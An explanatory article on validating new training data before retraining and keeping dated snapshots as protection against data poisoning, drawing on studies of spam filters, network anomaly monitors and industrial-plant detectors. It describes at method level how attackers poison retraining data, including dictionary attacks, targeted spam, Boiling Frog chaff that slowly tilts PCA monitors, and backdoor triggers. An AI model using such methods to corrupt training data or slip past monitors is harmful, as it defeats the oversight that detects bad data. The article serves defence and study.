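# Checking new training data before retraining, and keeping old data as protection against poisoning

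## How models are retrained and how new data can go wrong

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. To build a fraud detector, engineers collect past card payments, label each one as fraudulent or legitimate, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. The model then scores new, unlabelled payments. Customers, products and criminals change, so the examples go out of date, and engineers periodically retrain the model on newer data. Problems in that data can then affect the model, including the effects of a software bug and records planted by someone who wants the model to make a particular mistake.

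Engineers' two main precautions against this are testing new data before the model learns from it and keeping dated copies of older data that they can go back to.

### One retraining cycle

Suppose a payment company retrains its fraud model every Monday. It collects 10,000 payment records each week, which form one batch. The company trains on the last eight batches, so its training window holds 80,000 records. This schedule is plausible, since *DriftGAN* (2024), a paper on detecting changes in data, gives weekly or monthly retraining of a fraud model as its example of ordinary practice.

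The cycle starts with the company logging each payment's inputs (amount, time, country, type of merchant, age of the account) and the model's score. Real systems can collect far more data. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a large technology company where one day's data takes up several petabytes and has tens of thousands of inputs, and scheduled jobs retrain each model every few hours or days.

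Labelling comes next, and it is slow for fraud because customers find out about fraudulent payments when they read their statements. *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) puts the usual period for disputing a payment at one to three months, after which a company can presume that an undisputed payment was legitimate. Many labels in the training window are therefore provisional when the model is retrained. The newest batch will tend to show less fraud than older ones because customers have not yet reported all of it.

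Then the company runs its data check, which compares the new batch with reference data, meaning earlier data that the company has reason to think normal. If the batch passes, the company trains a new model from scratch on the 80,000 records. If it fails, the company keeps using last week's model. Blocking every retraining would keep out all bad new data, but the model would soon be too out of date to be useful. Each false alarm, meaning the rejection of a batch that would have done no harm, leaves the model somewhat less current.

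The new model still has to pass a test before it is used. In the system that Shankar and colleagues describe, each job holds back a small part of the newest records, tests the new model on them, and puts it into production if it does well enough. This catches failed training runs but is much weaker against bad data, because the held-back records come from the same source and share its faults. If a bug sets every amount to zero, a model that has learned to ignore amounts will do fine on test records whose amounts are also zero. A company can avoid this problem by comparing each new model with the one in use on a trusted test set, which is a fixed, protected set of examples. Because the set is fixed, it slowly goes out of date, so somebody has to renew it with care.

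The last step is to release the retrained model. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposed fraud detector for business bank deposits, includes a plan for this step, though nobody had yet put it into practice. Under the plan, responsible staff approve the retraining. A central registry then records each model's version number, training date, settings, test results and status, and every logged prediction carries the version of the model that made it. If something goes wrong, the company can use these records to find out which decisions came from which model.

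### Why teams retrain, and on which data

Huyen describes a company that paid consultants for a model to forecast demand for groceries. The model worked well at first. A year later, though nothing in it had changed, it was overestimating demand for some items, which expired on the shelf, and underestimating demand for others. Eventually the company could no longer use it.

Retraining costs money as well, however. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the two costs into one expression. Let c be the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one wrong prediction, N the number of predictions per period, and α = c / (eN). Then

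total cost = eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods),

where each period's error rate is that of the model then in use. Suppose a retraining costs the payment company 5,000 euros, a wrong decision costs 50 euros on average, and the model decides on 10,000 payments a week. Then α = 5,000 / 500,000 = 0.01, and a weekly retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by one percentage point. A bad batch turns the sum around: the company pays for the retraining and gets a higher error rate in return.

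Few teams do this arithmetic, and many companies choose the retraining frequency by gut feeling, according to Huyen. The alternative to a fixed schedule is to retrain when errors rise or when a statistical test reports a change. Dasari (2026) compared the two approaches in *When to Retrain*. When the model also learned from every new record, the choice made no practical difference. When models stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat both kinds of trigger after sudden and gradual changes, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. Among these models, triggers won only when old conditions kept coming back. The experiments used a simple linear model and gave it the true label immediately after each prediction. With fraud labels that arrive months late, a trigger based on errors would presumably do even worse. Teams that use triggers must also decide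 how much new data to wait for, because the standard detectors report a change without indicating how many new examples a reliable retraining needs (*When to Retrain after Drift*, 2026).

The choice of training data matters more for safety. A team can use a moving window, as the payment company does, and drop the oldest batch whenever it adds a new one. It can instead train on the full history, or it can fine-tune the existing model, which means training it a little further on the new data alone.

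Retraining on the window and retraining on the full history give similar accuracy. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) compared them on three sets of data-centre records used to predict failures of disks or computing jobs. Accuracy was the same on one set, about 1% better with the window on another, and up to 1.5% better with the full history on the third, which covered only 29 days. Retraining on the window used up to 25% less energy, but the model can forget patterns found only in older data. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) notes that behaviour found only in discarded apps may reappear later, and *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) raises the same problem for industrial processes. Fine-tuning takes the least computation of the three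 methods, though Huyen reports that many companies find the results too poor and go back to training from scratch.

These options differ in how long one bad batch can do damage. In the payment company's window, a bad batch makes up one eighth of the training data and drops out after eight Mondays. With a full history of 100 weeks, it would be only 1% of the data but would never drop out. With fine-tuning, later training may weaken what the model learned from the bad batch, but the company can never be sure that the effect is gone.

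### Three kinds of distribution shift

A data check is meant to detect change, but most change isn't malicious. A distribution shift is a change over time in P(X), how often different inputs X occur; P(Y), how often each label Y occurs; or P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the inputs.

**Inputs.** In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, when the payment company signs up a travel agency, the average payment rises from 40 to 90 euros, but a 500-euro payment from a new account is as likely to be fraud as it was before.

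In **label shift**, the frequency of each label, P(Y), changes, but the mix of inputs within each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, a gang buys a list of stolen card numbers, and fraud rises from 300 to 600 cases in 10,000, but the individual frauds look the same as before.

The relation between inputs and their correct labels can change, which is usually called concept drift. For example, late-night purchases of gift cards used to be harmless, but thieves now favour them, so the same input needs a different label.

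The kinds of shift can overlap, because a pure label shift also changes P(Y|X). Suppose some pattern is three times as common among frauds as among legitimate payments. When 3% of payments are fraudulent, a payment with that pattern has about an 8.5% chance of being fraud. If fraud doubles to 6%, that chance rises to about 16%. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, avoid the overlap by reserving label shift for problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. They put card fraud among problems where the inputs cause the label, so the stolen card numbers would not count as label shift under their strict definition. Later usage varies. Huyen requires P(X|Y) to stay the same but sets no condition about causes, while Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use the term for any change in P(Y) and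 add that the three kinds rarely occur in isolation.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured how much card payment data normally shifts by comparing four later periods of a public collection with the earliest 60% of the data. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had shifted by a statistically significant amount, and the fraud rate ranged from 3.13% to 4.32%. Yet Ozechi found no detectable change in the relation between inputs and label, and a fraud classifier trained on the early data did not get significantly worse. Dasari examined the same collection and also found widespread shift without consistent harm. On this data, a check that rejected every batch with significantly different inputs would have needlessly blocked almost all retraining.

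A test can also miss a change when retraining would help. On one of the data-centre datasets that Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used, a test on all the inputs found no change, although a model that was not retrained was at least 4% less accurate than the retrained models.

### Shift, corruption and poisoning

Natural shift is a change in the world that the model ought to learn, while corruption is accidental damage to the data. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an app release in which the sound does not work. Every input that depends on audio is then wrong for the users who updated, which harms any model trained on that day's records. They write that when there are tens of thousands of inputs, engineering bugs have almost always corrupted some of them. Huyen gives the example of an age field that switches from years to months. She also cites the technical head of a monitoring company,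 who attributed 80% of the shifts its service caught to human error. That is one person's estimate, but it is a reason to suspect a broken pipeline first.

In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately inserts, changes or removes training data to change what the model learns. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that an attacker can make the false data imitate a natural shift. The system then adapts to the false shift, or adapts too slowly to a real one. Detectors at the time could not tell real shifts from planted ones, so Korycki and Krawczyk set out to build one that could.

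The same change in a batch of data can have different causes, each needing a different response. Suppose the payment company finds 400 night-time purchases from new accounts one Monday, all labelled "legitimate", where a normal batch has 50. A retailer may have held a midnight sale. A software update may have recorded times in the wrong time zone, making afternoon purchases look like night-time ones. Or a gang may have opened accounts and made small, honest purchases at night, disputing none of them, so that the model will approve larger thefts later. The company should train on the records in the first case, repair them in the second and leave them out in the third. To tell which case it is facing, it has to look outside the batch, at the retailer's calendar, the log of software changes or the origin of the accounts.

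Attackers also differ in what they want. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, which aim to cause errors across a broad class of inputs, from targeted attacks, which aim at a particular input. An indiscriminate attack on the payment company might make the model block so many honest customers that staff switch it off. The paper's example of a targeted attack is a spammer who knows that a filter retrains periodically. Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages containing the same words as the planned advertisement in a different order, and the filter learns to let those words pass.

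A third aim is to plant a backdoor. The model learns from poisoned data to behave in a certain way only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase in the delivery note. A targeted attack determines the outcome of one case in advance, whereas an attacker with a backdoor can add the trigger to any payment at any time.

A trusted test set helps a defender detect some kinds of attack more than others. If the set has 5,000 examples, an indiscriminate attack that raises the error rate by three percentage points causes about 150 more mistakes, which is hard to miss. A targeted attack on one merchant with five payments in the set lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 points, well within normal week-to-week variation. A backdoor may not change the result at all, because the test examples probably don't contain the trigger.

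An attacker who controls even a modest share of the data is a concern. Someone who controls 200 of the company's records each week has 2% of every batch. Those records make up 0.25% of the training window after one week and 2% after eight. The attacker can place records with a chosen label without breaking into anything, by making payments and not disputing them.

### Two precautions that depend on each other

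The company checks new data before training and keeps old data so it can recover if it finds damage afterwards. It stores the old data as snapshots, which are dated, unchangeable copies of the dataset, and recovers by rolling back to an earlier model, an earlier snapshot or both.

Suppose poisoned records start arriving in week 1 and keep passing the check until the company notices in week 12. The time between when the first bad data enters and when it is discovered, here eleven weeks, is called the detection delay. By week 12 the training window covers weeks 5 to 12, and every batch in it contains poison, so retraining on it would produce another poisoned model. If the company deletes records as they leave the window, it has no clean training data left. With a snapshot from the week before the attack, it can train a clean model, but that model will have learned nothing from the last three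 months.

Storing a snapshot of old data doesn't detect damage, so a company will know to roll back only when something else reveals the problem, such as a data check, a drop in performance on the trusted test set, or a run of customer complaints. The same source also has to give some idea of when the problem began, or the company can't tell which snapshot predates it.

The check needs earlier batches for comparison. Without them, the company can still confirm that amounts are positive and that no field is empty, but it cannot tell whether 400 night-time purchases are many or few. The earlier batches also have to be clean, because if they contain poisoned records, next week's poisoned records will look normal.

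## The first checks on retraining data, and slow poisoning (2008–2009)

Clean earlier data is hard to get in computer security because attackers produce part of it. Spam filters learn from inboxes that spammers send mail to, and network monitors learn what is normal from links that also carry intruders' traffic. In 2008 researchers showed how an attacker could use this to ruin filters and monitors that retrain periodically. They also tested some early data checks, which worked well against crude attacks but failed against an attacker who was patient or had one narrow aim.

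### Testing what one message does to a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate, then sorts new mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure". The researchers assumed that an organisation retrains the filter every week on all the mail its staff receive. They also assumed that the attacker can choose the text of a message but not its headers, and that every attack message enters the training data correctly labelled as spam.

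Correctly labelled spam can still do harm because of the way SpamBayes scores words. For each word w it computes

P(w) = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of the spam messages in the training data that contain w, and h is the share of the legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 points to spam and a score near 0 to legitimate mail. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, then combines the most telling words of a message into one overall score. By default, a message scoring above 0.9 counts as spam, and one at 0.15 or below counts as legitimate.

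Suppose the training data holds 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "scaffolding" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and 2 of the spam. Its spam score is 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain every word in the dictionary. "Scaffolding" now appears in 103 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. A more common word that appeared in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages would start at the same score but rise only to 0.23. The attack does most of its damage through less common words, which often identify a message as real business.

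Nelson and colleagues tried this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, this list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would be better off without the filter.

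The attack messages were few but enormous. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail put together, so a simple limit on length would have caught it. An attacker could adapt to such a limit, though, and the paper's main defence looks at what a message does to the filter instead of what it looks like. The defence, called Reject On Negative Impact, works as follows for each new message:

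1. Draw 20 messages at random from an initial pool of training mail, and another 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Let both filters classify the 50 validation messages, and count how many more mistakes the new message causes.
4. Do this five times with fresh draws and take the average.
5. Leave the new message out of the real training data if the average damage is large.

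The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those two numbers rejects every attack message and none of the ordinary spam.

About half of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so the worst ordinary spam message kept roughly one legitimate message in six from being classified correctly. That is a large effect for a harmless message, and it arises because the tiny training set magnifies the effect of every message, harmful or not. One message in 21 has a great deal of influence, whereas the effect of one in 10,000 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

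Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment was small. All 120 harmless messages were spam, so it did not measure how often the check would reject unusual legitimate mail. The procedure also needs at least five small training runs per message, or at least 50,000 for a week's batch of 10,000. That many runs is practical for SpamBayes, which trains by counting words, but would not be for a large neural network.

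Reject On Negative Impact failed completely against a different attack in the same paper. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid might send the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and employees' names, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. In the experiments, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message and sent 300 attack messages changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

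The check could not tell these messages from ordinary spam. Its validation messages come from mail already received, which does not include the rival's bid. Few of the 50 messages mention the rival, so the filter classifies them about as well with the attack message as without it. A trusted test set has the same weakness on a larger scale. The customer could add mock bids to the validation set, but would first have to guess the attacker's target. Later attackers designed poison specifically to pass known filters.

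Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack messages in the training data and changing the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so higher thresholds might still separate them. The researchers trained a filter on half the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. Legitimate mail no longer landed in the spam folder, but with only 1% attack messages the filter marked nearly all the spam as "unsure", leaving the user to sort it by hand.

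### Letting models from different hours vote

Reject On Negative Impact requires a pool of reasonably clean, labelled mail, and network monitors often have no equivalent. An anomaly sensor reads the contents of packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. It learns from unlabelled traffic what normal packets look like and raises an alert at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat it as normal, and nobody can label millions of packets by hand to find the attacks first.

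*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) starts from the observation that most attacks are brief. A worm, for example, spreads for some hours until administrators disconnect or repair the infected machines. If a site divides its traffic into short time slices and trains a small model on each, a given attack should affect only a few of the models. The others, trained on data without the attack, will classify it as abnormal.

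The small models then vote on each packet that might go into the real training data. The packet's score is

score(j) = (1/W) × Σ wᵢ Lⱼᵢ,

where Lⱼᵢ is 1 if model i finds packet j abnormal and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the weight of model i, and W is the sum of the weights. Either all models count equally, or each counts in proportion to the number of packets it learned from, which worked slightly better. The site keeps the packet for training if the score is at most a threshold V, and otherwise moves it to a separate collection of abnormal traffic.

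V has to satisfy one condition. Let Nₚ be the largest share of the models that any single attack has poisoned. Those models accept the attack packet, and the remaining share, 1 − Nₚ, should reject it, so its score is 1 − Nₚ. The vote removes the packet only if that score is above V, which gives

1 − V > Nₚ.

In one of the tests, V was 0.35. With 100 equally weighted models, each built from a three-hour slice, an attack has to be present in 65 slices, or 195 hours of traffic (just over eight days), to survive the vote. With a lower V, the attacker would have to persist even longer, but the vote would also discard more harmless traffic, since it removes anything absent from too many slices, including requests for a new page on the website.

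Cretu and colleagues recorded about 500 hours of real traffic to three servers, roughly four million packets. They trained the small models on slices of the first 300 hours. Slices of three to five hours gave usable models, and three hours worked best. These models then voted on the packets from the next 100 hours. The researchers trained the sensor on the packets left after the vote and tested it on the last 100 hours.

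They did this with two existing sensors, Anagram and Payl. Without the vote, Anagram detected none of the attack packets on any of the three servers, because it had learned to treat the same attacks as normal. With the vote, it detected all of them. Payl's detection rates on the three servers rose from 0%, 40% and 64% to 77%, 61% and 87%. The average detection rate over both sensors and all three servers rose from about 17% to 87%, the fivefold gain that the paper reports.

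These rates cover only the 250 packets in the test period that the researchers knew to be attacks, because nobody could be certain what other attacks the traffic contained. The sensors also still flagged harmless packets. On the busiest server, Anagram flagged 0.10% of them after the vote, up from 0.07% before. With 775,000 packets in the test, that comes to about 775 false alerts, compared with 99 real attack packets. The paper proposes sending every flagged packet to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server to find out whether it does any damage.

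The sensor flagged more harmless packets when fewer than the full 100 small models voted, so having more history helped. The small models also take up far less space than the traffic they summarise, so a site without room for weeks of raw data can still include models from those weeks in the vote. To retrain from the original records, however, it needs a snapshot of them.

The method assumes that attacks are brief, and it fails when they are not. Cretu and colleagues inserted one attack packet into every slice and into the data the sensor would learn from. This made Nₚ equal to 1, so no useful threshold could satisfy the condition. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38% on the three servers. The rate of mistaken alerts stayed the same or fell slightly, so an administrator watching only that rate would not have noticed the problem.

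The proposed remedy was for sites to share models of the traffic they had classified as abnormal. An attacker who can saturate one server's traffic for weeks probably can't do so at many sites at once, so at least one site's vote will have classified the attack as abnormal. In the tests, one of three servers was poisoned, and its detection rate fell to an average of 45% to 52%. The rate returned to 100% once the server removed from its own model everything that the other two had classified as abnormal.

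This quick method took less than half a minute, but it also removed harmless features that were rare at other sites, and false alarms roughly doubled or more. Retesting the actual training packets against the other sites' models avoided this and took between 11 and 33 minutes. A dishonest partner could also exploit sharing by describing legitimate traffic as abnormal so that the others delete it. In 2023, researchers revisited voting across time periods and proved how much an attacker who is active for a limited time can change.

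### Boiling the frog

An attacker can persist without saturating anything. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied monitors that track traffic volume across a whole network in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. Their data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. Every five minutes the network recorded the traffic on 54 links, so each measurement was a list of 54 numbers.

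These numbers rise and fall together, with the time of day for instance, and a few patterns describe most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for finding such patterns. It looks for the direction in which the measurements vary most, then for the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. On Abilene, four directions were enough. The monitor splits each new measurement y into a part that the four directions can explain and a remainder r, and raises an alarm if

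‖r‖² > Q,

where ‖r‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in r, and Q is a threshold that the monitor derives from its training data. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, sends a great deal of extra volume along one route. The four usual patterns cannot account for it, so r is large.

In the week before such a flood, the attacker sends meaningless extra traffic, known as chaff, along the same route. The chaff makes the volume on that route vary more, so at the next retraining PCA tilts one of its directions towards the route. When the flood comes, the monitor's model accounts for most of it, and r stays small.

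The monitor missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. That rate doubled when chaff raised the average traffic on the route's links by 4%, and reached 24% when chaff raised that traffic by 10%. The attacker needed to see only the traffic at the point where the chaff entered the network, and added most of the chaff when traffic was already high. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) also considers an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. This attacker is unrealistically well informed, and could get 38% of floods past the monitor with the same 10% increase in average traffic.

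A sudden 10% increase might attract attention, so the researchers designed a slower version, called Boiling Frog after the folk tale of a frog that stays in a pot of water as it gradually heats. When traffic rose by 5% each week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of getting a flood through. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), the slow method needs much less chaff and only moderately more time.

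The slow attack exploits the weekly retraining. Each week the current monitor removes the measurements it flags as abnormal, and the next monitor is trained on the rest. In the first week the attacker adds a little chaff, and most of it passes. The monitor trained on that data tolerates slightly more chaff, so the attacker adds slightly more in the second week. The monitors keep getting worse this way, although no batch looks very different from the one before.

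Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack on simulated traffic whose daily pattern stayed the same from week to week. They had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much that the PCA monitor did not work reliably from one week to the next even without an attacker. Stable traffic should be the easy case for the defender, so the attack's success is more worrying. But the experiment did not measure how well the slow attack works when real changes in traffic are also altering the monitor.

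### Reference data that moves and reference data that stays fixed

The weekly monitor compares new traffic with a reference that changes over time. A natural alternative is to compare every batch with one trusted week from before the attack. Each approach has different weaknesses, which a simple example can show. Suppose a link carries 100 units of traffic in week 0, and a check rejects any batch whose traffic differs from the reference by more than 10%.

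| What happens to the traffic | Reference: the previous week | Reference: week 0 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker adds 30% in one week | Rejects the batch | Rejects the batch |
| An attacker adds 5% every week | Accepts every batch | Rejects from week 2, when traffic passes 110 |
| Honest traffic grows by 2% every week | Accepts every batch, correctly | Raises false alarms from week 5, when traffic passes 110 |
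| Honest traffic has fallen to 80 over some months, and an attacker pushes it to 105 in one week | Rejects a rise of 31% | Accepts a batch that is 5% above the reference |

The moving reference never catches the slow attacker because it drops old data. The fixed reference keeps that data, but it flags every lasting change as suspicious. It fails worse in the last row, where honest traffic has drifted so far down that the check has been raising false alarms for weeks, and the poisoned batch makes them stop.

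A check that measures only volume can't distinguish slow poisoning from legitimate growth. If legitimate traffic grew by 5% a week instead of 2%, the second and third rows would contain identical numbers. A fixed reference would probably have raised alarms most of the time with traffic as variable as Abilene's.

No team accepts this for long. The team can widen the tolerance, which gives the attacker more room, or replace the old reference week with a newer one. If it replaces the week every three months without carefully checking what has changed, the reference is moving again, only in longer steps, and an attacker can spread the poison over several of them. A fixed reference also keeps any poison it contained when it was chosen.

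Comparing each batch with both last week's data and the fixed reference takes little effort and gives more information than either comparison alone. If a batch passes against last week's data but fails against the fixed reference, the traffic has changed gradually, and somebody has to find out why before accepting the new level as normal.

Voting by time slices lies between the two. It compares a packet with many past periods at once, so a longer history forces an attacker to persist for longer. With V at 0.35, an attacker would have to persist for about eight days against the 300 hours in the experiment, and about eight months against a full year of three-hour slices. A new but harmless kind of traffic would also have to appear in about two thirds of the year's slices before the sensor could learn it, and by then the sensor would be badly out of date.

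### ANTIDOTE

The reply from Rubinstein and colleagues left the weekly schedule alone and changed how the monitor learns. Ordinary PCA looks for directions with high variance. Variance squares every deviation from the mean, so a few extreme measurements can dominate it, and chaff supplies exactly those. Adding more directions to the model did not help. Their new monitor, ANTIDOTE, therefore searches for directions with a high median absolute deviation:

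MAD = 1.486 × median of |rᵢ − median(r)|.

This measure of spread is the median (middle value) of the distances between each value and the median of the data. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

The seven measurements 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of about 1.3 and a MAD of about 1.5. If an attacker changes the 12 to 40, the standard deviation rises to 11.5, but the MAD stays the same because the median distance from the median is still 1. An attacker has to control about half of the data to push a median arbitrarily far.

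ANTIDOTE also applies this idea when it centres the data, using a multidimensional version of the median, and when it sets the alarm threshold, using medians. It bases the threshold on a Laplace distribution instead of the normal distribution used before, because the real remainders r included more extreme values than a normal distribution accounts for.

To compare the two monitors, Rubinstein and colleagues trained them on one week of real Abilene traffic with added chaff. They then simulated a flood on each of the network's 144 routes in each of the following week's 2,016 five-minute intervals. They chose two weeks in which ordinary PCA missed unusually few floods, which favoured the old method. With moderate amounts of chaff, the PCA monitor performed close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE kept a much better balance between missed floods and false alarms on nearly all routes. Without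 poisoning, the two performed almost equally well.

A median protects against bad measurements only while they are a minority, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who slightly alters more than half of the intervals in a week. ANTIDOTE also learns from scratch on each new week's traffic, as its predecessor did. It reduces the effect of each week's poison, but it keeps no fixed baseline against which someone could notice how far the traffic has shifted.

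### Slow poisoning of autoencoders

Many later monitors use neural networks instead of PCA. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a shorter code and then rebuild the input from that code. If it has learned from normal data, it rebuilds normal data well and unfamiliar data badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the error is large. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried slow poisoning on such a detector in *Can't Boil This Frog*, using data from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore.

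In the paper, the attacker falsifies one sensor, for example by reporting a low water level so that the controls keep filling a full tank. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. But only readings that raise no alarm enter the next training set, so the attacker has to work in small steps. One of the two methods moves the false readings part of the way from normal towards the planned attack, retrains the detector, and tries to go further.

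None of the ten sensor attacks succeeded at full strength, but four did after the researchers made them milder. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of those, and a stricter alarm threshold stopped the fourth. A false water level has to be consistent with the flow into the tank and the state of the pumps, which the attacker did not control. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind are hard to manipulate because the laws of physics tie their inputs together.

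A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, removed much of that reassurance by repeating the experiment with seven attacks on the same plant. The simple step-by-step method now succeeded on six of them in every configuration, and on the seventh only when the detector used very short stretches of readings. Some attacks needed a single poisoned sequence and others as many as 39.

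Differences in set-up may partly explain the reversal. In the earlier paper, some false readings were at 1.8, far outside the normal range of 0 to 1. The later paper recreated the attacks by altering normal readings by at most the full width of the normal range. Neither paper ran a PCA monitor or ANTIDOTE on the same data, so they do not show that autoencoders resist slow poisoning better than the methods of 2009. Kravchik and colleagues still found some natural resistance, because the attacker often had to inject more poisoned data than there was original training data. That takes time, during which an operator may notice or the plant may change.

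They also tested ways to slow the attacker down. A lower alarm threshold blocked many of the attacks, and on this plant it could go down to a quarter of its original value before the detector began to flag normal readings. Using longer stretches of readings also made poisoning harder and reduced general detection performance by only 2% to 4%. The most promising result came from running two detectors side by side, one on short stretches and one on long ones, with an alarm if either found an anomaly. On artificial data, an attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to get a large attack past the short-range detector alone, 5 to get it past the long-range detector alone, and 62 to get it past both at once.

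## Automatic data checks in production systems (2018–2019)

The checks of 2008 and 2009 each protected a single spam filter or network monitor from an attacker. Ten years later, large companies were retraining hundreds of models, and damage to their data often came from a bug in another team's software. Google and Amazon each built a system that checks new batches automatically, and both released open-source versions in 2018. The engineers designed these systems mainly to catch accidental corruption, but the same checks also apply to poisoned batches.

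### Google's schema

Colyer, in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, retells a failure at Google. A model retrained every day on the previous day's queries, and a separate program supplied one of its inputs, a number. That program began to fail on some queries and returned the error code −1 instead of the real number. Nothing crashed, because −1 was a permitted value. The model then trained on the affected queries, error codes included, and its results on such queries got worse.

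Google's system for catching such errors is the subject of a paper by Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. Hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. It works as follows:

1. A program computes summary statistics for each input in a batch, such as the share of missing values, the range of a number or the frequency of each category.
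2. From these statistics it infers a schema, which is a list of expectations about the data. For example, an input must always be present, or must take one of a few known values.
3. Engineers correct the schema by hand. They review changes to it and keep its past versions, as they do with source code.
4. The program compares the statistics of each new batch with the schema and reports every mismatch as an anomaly. An engineer on call gets an alert.
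5. The engineer repairs the data if they are wrong. If the world has changed, the engineer updates the schema.

At the payment company, the inferred schema might require a positive amount and a payment channel of "web", "app" or "phone". When customers start paying with their watches, the value "watch" raises an alert, and the system proposes adding it to the list. This saves work but makes approval very easy, and an engineer who accepts every proposal ends up with a schema that permits whatever has arrived so far. The first version of the schema has a similar weakness, since if it is inferred from a batch full of −1 codes, it will permit −1 unless somebody notices.

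Some errors show up only when two sets of data are compared. Mewald and Polyzotis (2018) explain in *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation*, which announced the open-source version, that a schema can also limit how much the data may change between successive batches. The system can compare the training data with the live data that the model is scoring. Sometimes the same record has different values in the two sets. For example, if an input is the number of clicks on a page so far, a program that looks it up again at training time will get a higher number than the model saw. The system finds such cases by matching records one by one. In other cases each record is correct but the training data contains the wrong mix of records, perhaps because of a bug in the code that selects the sample.

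Both comparisons would have helped detect the −1 codes, but only for a while. On the day of the failure, −1 became more common in the live data than in the training data or the previous day's batch. Once the faulty records had entered the training data, the live and training data looked alike again, and so did successive batches. An alert that nobody acts on in the first days may therefore stop before anyone has fixed the problem.

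Google's system also uses the schema to test the training code. It generates random records that satisfy the schema and runs the training code on them for a few steps. For example, code that takes the logarithm of an input will fail on zero or a negative number, and a schema that requires only an integer permits both. A few hundred records were often enough to expose a mistake, and 6% of these test runs found one.

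Google also looked at what teams did with the alerts. According to Colyer's summary, the system was running on more than 700 training pipelines, and over 30 days the teams fixed most of the anomalies it detected. They usually made only a few edits to the generated schema. The fixes are good evidence that engineers found the alerts worth acting on, but they do not show how much bad data the system missed, since nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed. Poisoned records can also satisfy every rule in a schema. The gang that makes small, honest purchases to mislead the fraud model produces records with positive amounts, known channels and complete fields.

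### Amazon's unit tests for data

Programmers routinely write unit tests, small automatic tests that each check one expectation about a piece of code. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to data. With the paper's system at Amazon, an engineer writes down what should be true of a dataset. The system then works out which statistics it needs to check this and computes them in as few passes over the data as it can.

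Their example is a service that streams videos and trains a recommender on its log files. The engineer might require that:

- every record has a customer number and a title;
- no combination of customer, country, device and title occurs twice;
- viewing starts before it ends;
- the log contains no more different titles than the catalogue does;
- the system can predict a customer's country from the postcode and city with 99% precision.

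The last test catches errors that simpler rules miss. "France" is a valid country and "Berlin" a valid city, but a batch that often combines them probably has a fault.

Each test can produce a warning or an error. In the example, the system gives a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its past mean, and an error if it is more than four away. Suppose the payment company's weekly batches average 10,000 records with a standard deviation of 150. A batch then causes a warning if it is more than 450 records above or below the average, and an error if it is more than 600 away. A failed import that delivers half the records will cause an error, but an attacker can add 200 records to an average batch without causing a warning.

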